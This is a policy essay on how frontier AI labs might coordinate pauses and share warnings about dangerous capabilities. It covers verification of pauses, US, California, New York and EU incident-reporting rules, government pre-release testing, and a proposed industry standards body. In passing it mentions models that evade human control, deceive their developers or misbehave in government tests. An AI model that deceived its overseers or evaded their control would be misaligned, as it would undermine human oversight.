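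Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and asked who would write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position has the most to gain from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. This doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the leader decide how long a pause lasts. Trump dismissed the fears of catastrophe as "a hoax", and within a week of the essay, four subscribers sued over the alleged slowdown pact.

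### What Anthropic's delay achieved

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large collection of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

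*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a complete pause as impossible and undesirable. It proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. Under the speed limit, a lab that finished a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

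The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time each measure would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported these median delays:

| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

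The six-week postponement of pretraining, by contrast, delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working in the meantime and would start the later training run with better methods. A waiting period slows the research itself because researchers can't use the newest model for it.

These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thought the estimate for pretraining was slightly too low. The figures for the longer waiting period also rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has some motive to show that his measures are insufficient. But its reasoning about pretraining seems sound, and two or three days is little to gain from losing six weeks of lead. A better defense of Anthropic's decision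 is that it was meant to produce a safer model. The strength of that defense depends on how the company's staff used the six weeks, which outsiders can't yet judge.

Lifland disagreed with Amodei more fundamentally about how much time labs need. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thought this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that although Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, its lead also pushes them to build stronger models faster.

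None of the pauses tested whether rivals would stop together, because each lab announced its own decision and none made it conditional on a competitor doing the same. In the first table's terms, Anthropic accepted some of the disadvantage of pausing alone. Its rivals may now think it more likely to pause next time, which would be worth more than two or three days if it led to a joint agreement.

### How could anyone check a pause?

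Verification matters most in the harder game, where a lab that races alone gets 5. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and two labs agree to pause for a year. If both keep the agreement, each gets 4 a month, or 48 in total. If one cheats from the start, it gets 5 a month until its rival finds out and starts racing too, and 2 a month after that. A cheater caught after one month gets only 27 in total. To get more than 48, it would have to stay hidden for more than eight months.

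The last months of a pause are a weak point, because a lab that starts cheating then may finish before anyone notices. If both labs expect this, each has less reason to keep its promise earlier. A pause that lasts until both labs meet a safety threshold is less vulnerable than one with a fixed end date, because neither lab knows which month will be the last.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a mechanism for slowing or pausing AI worldwide, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control. It said that all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. They would all need to take part because a lab that stops alone falls behind and achieves little for safety, as a summary from Fudan University explains. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley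 University, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all. Inspectors who could confirm a pause would do more to address that doubt than further written statements.

Embedded evaluators are the most practical inspectors today. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise about pace and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator with an employee's access could see which training jobs are running, which models researchers are using and how the lab has assigned its chips. Labs have fought over what evaluators may publish, but checking a pause should cause fewer disputes than assessing a model, because the evaluator could report only whether the lab had kept its promise, without revealing methods or test results.

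Evaluators can miss work that a company hides, so researchers have also looked for technical checks. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having specialized AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect the records from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run had produced each one. A secret run on many chips would probably leave a fingerprint that the developer couldn't explain. The scheme needs secure chips and a reliable list of who owns them, so it would take years to set up and couldn't help labs that want to pause next month.

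A pause on large pretraining runs is much easier to verify than a pause on research, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, while research consists of many small experiments that look like ordinary computing work. But the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that stopping a pretraining run while research continues gains very little time. Labs might do better to limit the total computing power they use for research, since an inspector can count hours of chip use without judging how dangerous each experiment is.

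The code-breaking pause that the NSA requested in the fall apparently included no inspections, so Anthropic's researchers couldn't be sure whether their American competitors had stopped too, let alone what Chinese labs were doing. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Without these steps, even if American labs could check each other, they would have to limit any pause to the time they could lose without falling behind, which Amodei's figures put at 6 to 12 months at most.

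Nobody could install evaluators at every lab within a few days after one lab discovers a capability jump. A short delay in releasing a model is easier to check, because competitors can see whether the model is on sale. But they can't see who is using it privately, as Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before its announcement, or whether the lab is using it to build its next model.

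## Should a government office be the hub?

A government office could pass warnings between labs that won't speak to each other, and it could reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum. It could also use a law from the Korean War to protect labs that agree to a joint delay. By December 2026 labs were giving several US agencies information about their models, but none of those agencies had a clear duty to tell one lab what another had found.

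### A proposal from 2024

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted to extend coordinated disclosure from software flaws to dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. Its *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, describes this route for a report:

1. A finder discovers the ability. This is usually the lab's own testing team, but it could be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
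2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a single federal office that takes reports from everyone.
3. The coordinator works out what kind of danger it is and forwards serious reports to a working group led by the agency that knows most about it. The health department would lead on biological weapons, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on cyberattacks.
4. The defenders in that group, which can include agencies, AI labs and companies such as DNA manufacturers, prepare before attackers learn of the ability.

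A report would be due when a model does well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The proposal takes its examples from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. It leaves the exact threshold to a later standard, but warns that one official might read a "high" danger as ten expected deaths and another as a thousand. Several experts also wanted the office to track small improvements, which can add up to a serious danger without any single jump.

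The office would be cheap to run. The proposal estimates that 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, or roughly 2 to 19 a week. Reports would leave out a model's architecture, training data and training techniques, so the office would not hold the secrets that labs most want to protect.

The proposal is much less clear about warning rivals. It counts AI labs among the defenders, but it also suggests contracts in which agencies promise to protect a lab's report from unauthorized disclosure to competitors. Such a contract would have to explicitly allow the office to tell other labs which ability to test for.

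In one hypothetical example, a lab finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A hostile country builds a similar model a year later and achieves little with it. Project Glasswing followed a similar plan, though Anthropic ran it rather than a government agency. But no other American lab gets a warning in the example. The one-year lead also looks optimistic now, given how quickly open-weight models catch up.

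Biden's order required some labs to report test results to the Commerce Department, and the proposal would have built on that requirement. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and Congress has not created the coordinator.

### What the law makes labs report

State and European laws now require labs to report some incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and Counsel Stack reproduces its reporting rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a much shorter reporting deadline (see the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The EU AI Act leaves the deadline vague, but a voluntary code of practice specifies one.

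| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable safety agency in urgent cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
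| EU AI Act and its code | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A rival lab would probably never see any of these reports. California officials may send one to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't mention other developers, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. Even the copies that go to lawmakers may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). A competitor can read the state's anonymized annual summary if the legislature makes it public. The first is due on January 1, 2027, so a competitor might learn about an incident from early 2026 almost a year late, without the name of the lab. New York's first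 summary is due in 2028, according to PolicyRisk. In Europe, the AI Office must protect trade secrets and has no duty to alert other labs.

A capability jump might not lead to a report. In California, an incident generally requires that someone has already been hurt, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the earlier example of a lab whose unreleased model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, there is no incident because the model hasn't hurt or deceived anyone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that companies don't have to tell the emergency office about a specific danger they discover.

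Labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send both states confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This requirement is the part of the laws most likely to reveal a capability jump early. But New York requires the summaries only every three months, according to Wiley's alert, and a rival could train and release a similar model in that time.

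The Hugging Face breach also fell outside the state laws, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. The European code comes closer to covering it, with a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and a two-day deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It is less certain how the European rules apply to a research prototype that no customer can use, and OpenAI blamed most of the activity on such a prototype.

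### Government testers and the review before release

A government office that tests several labs' models can notice, before any incident, that two of them have acquired the same ability. Britain's AI Security Institute publicly reported that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded its trend for cyber capabilities. Any lab could read the results, but only after the models had been announced. The institute was slower to share a finding privately in July, when it took six days to tell OpenAI that the company's model had misbehaved in one of the institute's tests.

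The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models before release under voluntary agreements and focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews in May 2026, according to a news story reposted in TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). CAISI can therefore see models from SpaceXAI, which doesn't belong to the Forum.

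On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered a second kind of review. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a framework for labs to voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models count as powerful, based on a classified test of cyber abilities. The order also says officials should share these assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". That clause would let an official warn Lab B about what Lab A's model can do, but the order doesn't require it.

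Agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on people briefed at the White House, reported several details that would make it a poor warning system:

- It covers only closed models and has no clear definition of which ones count as state of the art.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office runs it.
- The government encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

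By the time a model is nearly ready for release, a lab may have been using it internally for weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A safety team that finds something alarming on a Friday night needs one number to call. Axios found that the framework also doesn't cover how companies should publicly report incidents before a release. At the August meeting, the White House would not let companies photograph the document, so staff are partly relying on memory.

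Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Smaller developers had less information. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who would get early access to them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not determine.

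The June order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. It is closer to CERT/CC than to the clearing house labs would need, because it coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If Lab A's model found a flaw in a browser, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed, but it has no stated role in telling Lab B that models have become good at finding such flaws.

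### The AI-ISAC that has yet to open

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, where companies could exchange warnings about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Seven months later, Nick Andersen of CISA called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No launch had been reported by early December.

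The AI-ISAC could still be useful if it opens, since companies outside the Forum might join. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* raised two objections to an earlier version of the idea. A center responsible for every AI risk might receive so many reports that it would miss the urgent ones, and a private body might not protect secrets with national security implications well enough. Giving dangerous capabilities their own form and staff would be a simple remedy for the first problem.

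Companies have a voluntary government channel for reporting attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. CISA (2025) published a playbook explaining how to use it and what the agency does with a report. But members of such a channel may still fear lawsuits. In July 2026 CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a new family of councils for critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). An earlier council had given companies legal protection when they discussed incidents as a group, but the new charter leaves that out, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Labs should not assume that an official's presence exempts their discussions from antitrust law.

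### Talks under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers real protection. It lets competitors make a "voluntary agreement" under government sponsorship and gives them a defense if someone later brings an antitrust case. Unlike the officials' approval in *Socony-Vacuum*, this defense has the authority of Congress behind it. The process works roughly as follows:

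1. The President, or an official acting for the President, finds a possible direct threat to national defense or preparations for it.
2. A sponsoring agency sets rules for the talks and announces a meeting at least seven days in advance. Antitrust officials attend, and the agency keeps a full transcript.
3. The companies and the agency draft an agreement, and the sponsor certifies that it is necessary.
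4. The Attorney General must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one would reasonably achieve the purpose.
5. Companies sign up, then carry out "plans of action" for particular tasks.

The original law gave companies broad immunity for anything the President requested under an agreement (White & Case, 2020). Congress later narrowed that immunity, so a company must now prove that it followed the agreement, and it loses the defense if its purpose was to break antitrust law.

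The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were short of masks, drugs and equipment. Suppliers needed to discuss who could make what and where to send it. According to One News Page's *US seeking industry cooperation on future medical supplies*, a FEMA official said the government had used the provision only twice before to let competitors discuss prices and supply.

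FEMA announced the first meeting on May 12, 2020, according to Healthcare Ready's *Defense Production Act and its Use Against COVID-19*. The Attorney General made the required finding in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, and the agreement took effect on August 17. The process took 97 days during a national emergency. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement, Manufacture and Distribution of Critical Healthcare Resources* provided for a committee and for plans of action that the agency could switch on and off. The agreement was to last five years, and FEMA was still publishing notices about its plans in May 2021.

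Labs would have to complete this process before discovering a capability jump, so that a plan of action was ready for FEMA's equivalent to activate. The plan might let safety staff discuss any danger on a fixed list and, if the sponsor agreed, hold back their models for up to 30 days. This would protect a joint delay better than any other existing route. It could also be a defense against customers' lawsuits, unlike a business review letter. An official would probably have to join every call, so the agency would need someone on duty at weekends.

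The main obstacle is political. The June order describes advanced AI as a national security matter, so an agency could probably justify the first step. But the administration has called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", and labs cannot begin a voluntary agreement without a willing sponsor. An agreement limited to warnings would be easier for the administration to accept.

### What a government office can do that labs can't

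An office could greatly reduce the antitrust risk of a warning even without section 708. Suppose Lab A tells the office on Friday that its model can write browser exploits, and the office tells Lab B to test for this before Lab B's launch on Wednesday. The two labs have not spoken or agreed on anything. If Lab B then delays its launch, it is responding to a government warning. The office could also combine reports as an escrow agent would, so that a second lab's discovery immediately made the first lab's report more urgent.

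A government office could reach many more people than the Forum can. Its staff could call startups that have never heard of the Forum, as well as SpaceXAI and the companies that make DNA to order. DNA companies could respond to a warning by checking their customers' orders more carefully, even though they can't make the AI model itself safer.

Officials also know things that labs don't. They may have intelligence that a foreign state is already using the ability. They can also run tests that would be risky for a lab. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that someone who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving them without authorization. Government scientists with the right clearances could legally run such a test.

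But classified information is hard to share. A LessWrong forum post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, objected that most lab staff have no security clearance, so a classified process would exclude the people who build and test the models. The office would need to write a short unclassified version of each warning, and a line such as "Test for browser exploits before release" would usually be enough.

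### Why a lab might not call

Existing government channels are slow, which is a serious weakness. California allows 15 days for a report, the federal review can take 30 days, and the AI-ISAC had not opened after 16 months. These delays come from particular rules and decisions, so an office with a duty officer and the authority to send warnings could be faster.

Leaks are harder to prevent, because the office would hold a list of the most dangerous things American AI models can do, and foreign spies would want it. Leaving training methods out of reports limits the damage. A date and a lab's name would still be valuable to a competitor or an investor, so the office should delete both once it has checked a report.

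Labs may also fear that a report will be used against them. The state laws penalize companies for breaking the rules, including by failing to report. California can seek up to $1 million per violation and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. These penalties are small for a leading lab, and a report that reveals carelessness could do more harm by attracting an investigation or a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum stays out of mandatory reporting.

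Labs also worry about political pressure. Since February 2026, the Pentagon has been in a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2 to 1 in September. A month earlier, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

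The dispute was about a contract, and nobody punished Anthropic for reporting a danger. But a company in a fight with one part of the government has reason to wonder how another part will use what it discloses. The government's treatment of Anthropic's models is more relevant. On June 12, ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing system, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, a related model Anthropic had released to the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this removed the models from public access and sent a message to other labs. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

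The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, and it can't show that OpenAI complied because it feared similar treatment. It also concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that telling officials about a dangerous new ability might prevent a launch, while a competitor that tested less carefully would have nothing to report.

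The cryptography case is evidence on the other side. In the summer, months after the dispute began, Anthropic took its concerns to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Distrust did not stop Anthropic from reporting a grave danger, but it might stop a lab from reporting an uncertain test result, and early warnings help most while results are still uncertain.

Congress could make labs more willing to warn the office by barring agencies from using a warning to punish the lab that sent it or to decide who gets a government contract. It could also put the office in an agency that doesn't regulate anyone, such as CAISI, though CAISI's parent department imposed the export controls. Labs should also stay free to warn each other. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes its coordinator as "a floor (rather than a ceiling)" for sharing information, so a lab that distrusted the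 office could still warn a rival directly.

### Labs in other countries

An American office would have trouble warning the foreign labs whose models may be hardest to recall. The White House framework relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models, including the strongest Chinese ones. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Europe's reporting duty can cover a Chinese lab that offers a powerful enough model in the EU, even if the model is open-weight, but the report goes only to Brussels.

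An American government hub would also have trouble working with friendly countries. Much of Google DeepMind's staff works in London, and France's Mistral releases large open-weight models. An American official can't give either group a classified briefing without special arrangements. In June the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models, and labs would lose one of the few testers that can compare those models.

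Governments could pass warnings to each other, and each could then tell its own labs. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests starting with close intelligence allies and using wider nonproliferation agreements to reach other countries. This would work better for Mistral, which is French, than for DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Chinese officials might suspect that an American warning about a dangerous ability was meant to slow their labs down, and American officials might worry that the warning would show those labs what to build. If other developers are likely to reach the ability within months, a public notice naming it and a safe way to test for it would reach every lab at once, including those that no government hub can contact.

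## Which design would work best in the first 72 hours?

A public notice reaches every lab at once, but it is a poor choice when a useful warning would also describe how to produce the danger. The lab giving the warning then has to choose whom to tell and whether to use a direct line between safety leads, a members' forum, a neutral clearing house, an industry standards body with power over its members, or a government office. This section compares these options by following one invented case through a weekend.

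### The case

At 9 a.m. on a Friday, Lab A's testers find that an unreleased model gives novices serious help with biological weapons, which the previous version did not. The only large change was a training method that rewards the model for solving long laboratory problems in a simulator. Lab A's researchers think rivals are probably using the method too, because several have published papers on parts of it.

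Lab B plans to release a model on Monday at 9 a.m., 72 hours after the discovery. Startup C plans to publish the weights of an open model that morning. Lab B could add a filter or withdraw its model after launch, but Startup C could do neither once people had downloaded the weights.

Lab A has to name the ability in its warning and roughly describe the training method. Labs that already use the method will learn little from a short description, but others may learn how to build a better science model. Lab A can limit this damage by making the warning conditional: "If you have rewarded a model for solving long laboratory problems, test it for help with biological weapons before release." Nobody has to reply, so no rival has to reveal how it trains its models.

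Lab B can't get a firm answer by Monday. Its staff could run a set of automated questions in an afternoon, but a trial with human novices takes weeks. If the automated score is worrying, Lab B could decide alone to block most biology questions, release the model only to a few trusted customers, or wait. The times below are estimates, except where they come from real events.

### A direct line between safety leads

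By 11 a.m. Lab A's testers have repeated the result, and the head of safety phones their counterpart at Lab B. If Lab A's lawyers approved a rule for such calls months ago, nobody else has to approve this one. Lab B's testers can start testing on Friday afternoon and take a result to the executive in charge of the launch on Saturday.

Without such a rule, the call will probably wait for a lawyer to consider antitrust, trade secrets and the danger of a leak. An article in Lawfare points out that even a perceived antitrust risk can stop a cautious company. The actual antitrust risk here is small, because the warning goes one way, concerns a weapon and doesn't mention a launch. But Lab A's head of safety may also remember the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, and want written permission before calling.

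Direct lines also become hard to maintain as the number of labs grows. Connecting every pair among *n* labs takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, which is 15 for six labs and 45 for ten. Startup C is probably not on anyone's list. Even at Lab B, the call achieves little if the head of safety can't reach someone on Saturday who has the authority to postpone the launch.

### A members' forum

Lab A could instead send one message to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement already covers capabilities of concern and lets recipients use the information only for safety. The Forum's staff would pass the message to the other five members. The Forum has not published its response times, so the best guide is GIFCT, which took a little over two hours to activate its protocol after one attack and more than 20 hours after another. At those speeds, the members would get the message between early Friday afternoon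 and Saturday morning.

GIFCT had an easier decision because anyone could see that an attack had happened, whereas the Forum's staff would have only one company's test result. They could avoid a long argument by forwarding the message without assessing it and marking it as unconfirmed.

The trouble is more likely to come on Saturday, when the members hold a call to compare results and somebody will want to ask Lab B whether it is still launching on Monday. An antitrust lawyer on the call should stop that question, and Lab B should make that decision after the call. Startup C isn't a member, so it hears nothing unless someone at the Forum is allowed to phone outsiders.

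### A neutral clearing house

A clearing house can privately ask every lab whether it uses the training method, then describe the danger in full only to those that do. Lab A can't safely do this itself, because it would be asking its competitors for their technical secrets.

The extra step takes time. Lab A sends its records at 11 a.m., and the clearing house's biologist spends the afternoon checking them. The clearing house sends out the question that evening. Lab B answers on Saturday morning and gets the full warning at noon, with 45 hours left. Startup C can get the warning at the same time if it signed up earlier.

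Much could go wrong in those 25 hours. The biologist may be away, or Lab B's staff may not want to describe their training to a stranger at the weekend. The question also reveals information, since every lab that receives it will wonder why the method suddenly matters. Lab B may hesitate to postpone a launch because of an anonymous warning, unless the clearing house also sends a test that Lab B can run. CERT/CC does similar work on software flaws, but usually over weeks, so its record is little evidence of what a clearing house could do in a single weekend.

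### A standards body with power over its members

In a members' forum, Lab B can read the warning and launch anyway. A standards body could order Lab B to run the test first, if Lab B had agreed to obey such orders when it joined. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body in September 2026 but had not said whether it could give binding orders.

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body that would define which models count as frontier and test them for dangerous abilities. At first, labs would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became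 serious enough.

Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body and hoped it would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his competitors Amodei and Altman also favored outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models.

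The government's part then fell through when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia also objected, and that the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

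So the labs went ahead without government oversight. The Information reported on September 24 that they hoped to launch a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would decide how labs should test models before release, how they should report safety incidents and who is qualified to audit them. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

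The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, since the Commerce Department's CAISI already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources. People under discussion for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes of METR was a possible scientific adviser. 李 notes that the group had not formally approached everyone on the list. These details date from late September, before the labs' target date in early December.

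### How SAFA compares with FINRA

The labs took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for US brokers, monitors markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

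| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Members | Most firms that sell securities to the US public, which must join by law | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Not announced |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | Undecided |

SAFA would therefore be structured like FINRA but lack the source of FINRA's power. Brokers obey FINRA because a ban would force them out of the business. A lab that disliked an order from SAFA could leave, as X left GIFCT, and launch its model the next day. Karpf (2026) made a similar objection to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had likened the plan to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

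Supervision also matters for antitrust. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer who wasn't a member, and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court exempted the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC had power over them and had used it. If SAFA ordered labs to stop working with a startup that failed its tests, it would be in much the same position as the exchange in *Silver*.

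Even FINRA is slow for a 72-hour emergency. Its members have up to 30 days to report many kinds of misconduct. When FINRA seeks an emergency order against a firm, its rules normally allow up to 15 days for a hearing. It can act much sooner when its rules define the trigger in advance. For example, it can halt US trading in a foreign company's over-the-counter shares once a regulator abroad has halted trading in them.

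A standards body for AI would need a similar rule to help in this case. If one member reports that its model gives serious help with biological weapons and supplies a test, the rule might require every member that uses the same training method to run the test before its next release. Lab A reports on Friday, a panel confirms on Saturday that the report meets the conditions, and the order reaches Lab B on Sunday. Lab B must then run the test before it launches. But if the panel has to debate how dangerous the model is, it probably won't reach a decision by Monday.

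Panel members would also need to be independent, so executives from Lab A should not vote on whether a competitor may launch. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, though they could pay for shared testing equipment. It also points out that evaluators today see only what each lab chooses to show them, one release at a time. Lab B could therefore keep the panel from checking its test results unless it had promised access beforehand.

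### Would the largest labs write rules against smaller rivals?

Whoever runs SAFA could use it to shut out competitors, because they will decide what counts as a frontier model and what its developer has to prove. A 30-day review would be a nuisance for Google, which has many other products to sell, but it could use up much of the remaining cash of a startup with only one. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would ban all open-weight releases, even though it sounds sensible. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this kind of barrier, especially for developers of open models, who may have little say in the standards.

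Hassabis anticipated part of the problem. His proposal exempts startups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, and puts open-source representatives on the board. But the exemption could also cover Startup C, whose model might score too low on general benchmarks to count as frontier and still be dangerous in biology. SAFA had a similar gap in September, when its first round of assessments looked likely to leave out Meta and many open-model developers.

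The objection is much stronger against rules on who may release a model than against rules on passing on warnings. SAFA could require its members to acknowledge a warning within 12 hours and run the test that comes with it. It could also give non-members the same warning and test for free. That would take a startup a day or two of work, and it would be hard to use against one.

### A government office

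Of the five designs, a federal office with a duty officer is the most likely to reach Startup C before it publishes its weights, though it is not clear that labs had such an office to call in 2026. If Lab A phoned the office at 11 a.m., a government biologist with a security clearance would read the test records that afternoon. By evening the office would have called Lab B, Startup C and the companies that make DNA to order, without any of the labs speaking to each other.

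Officials could also ask both developers to wait. Such requests influenced developers in 2026, when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 and several labs paused their code-breaking work. The government can sometimes do more than ask, as it did when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

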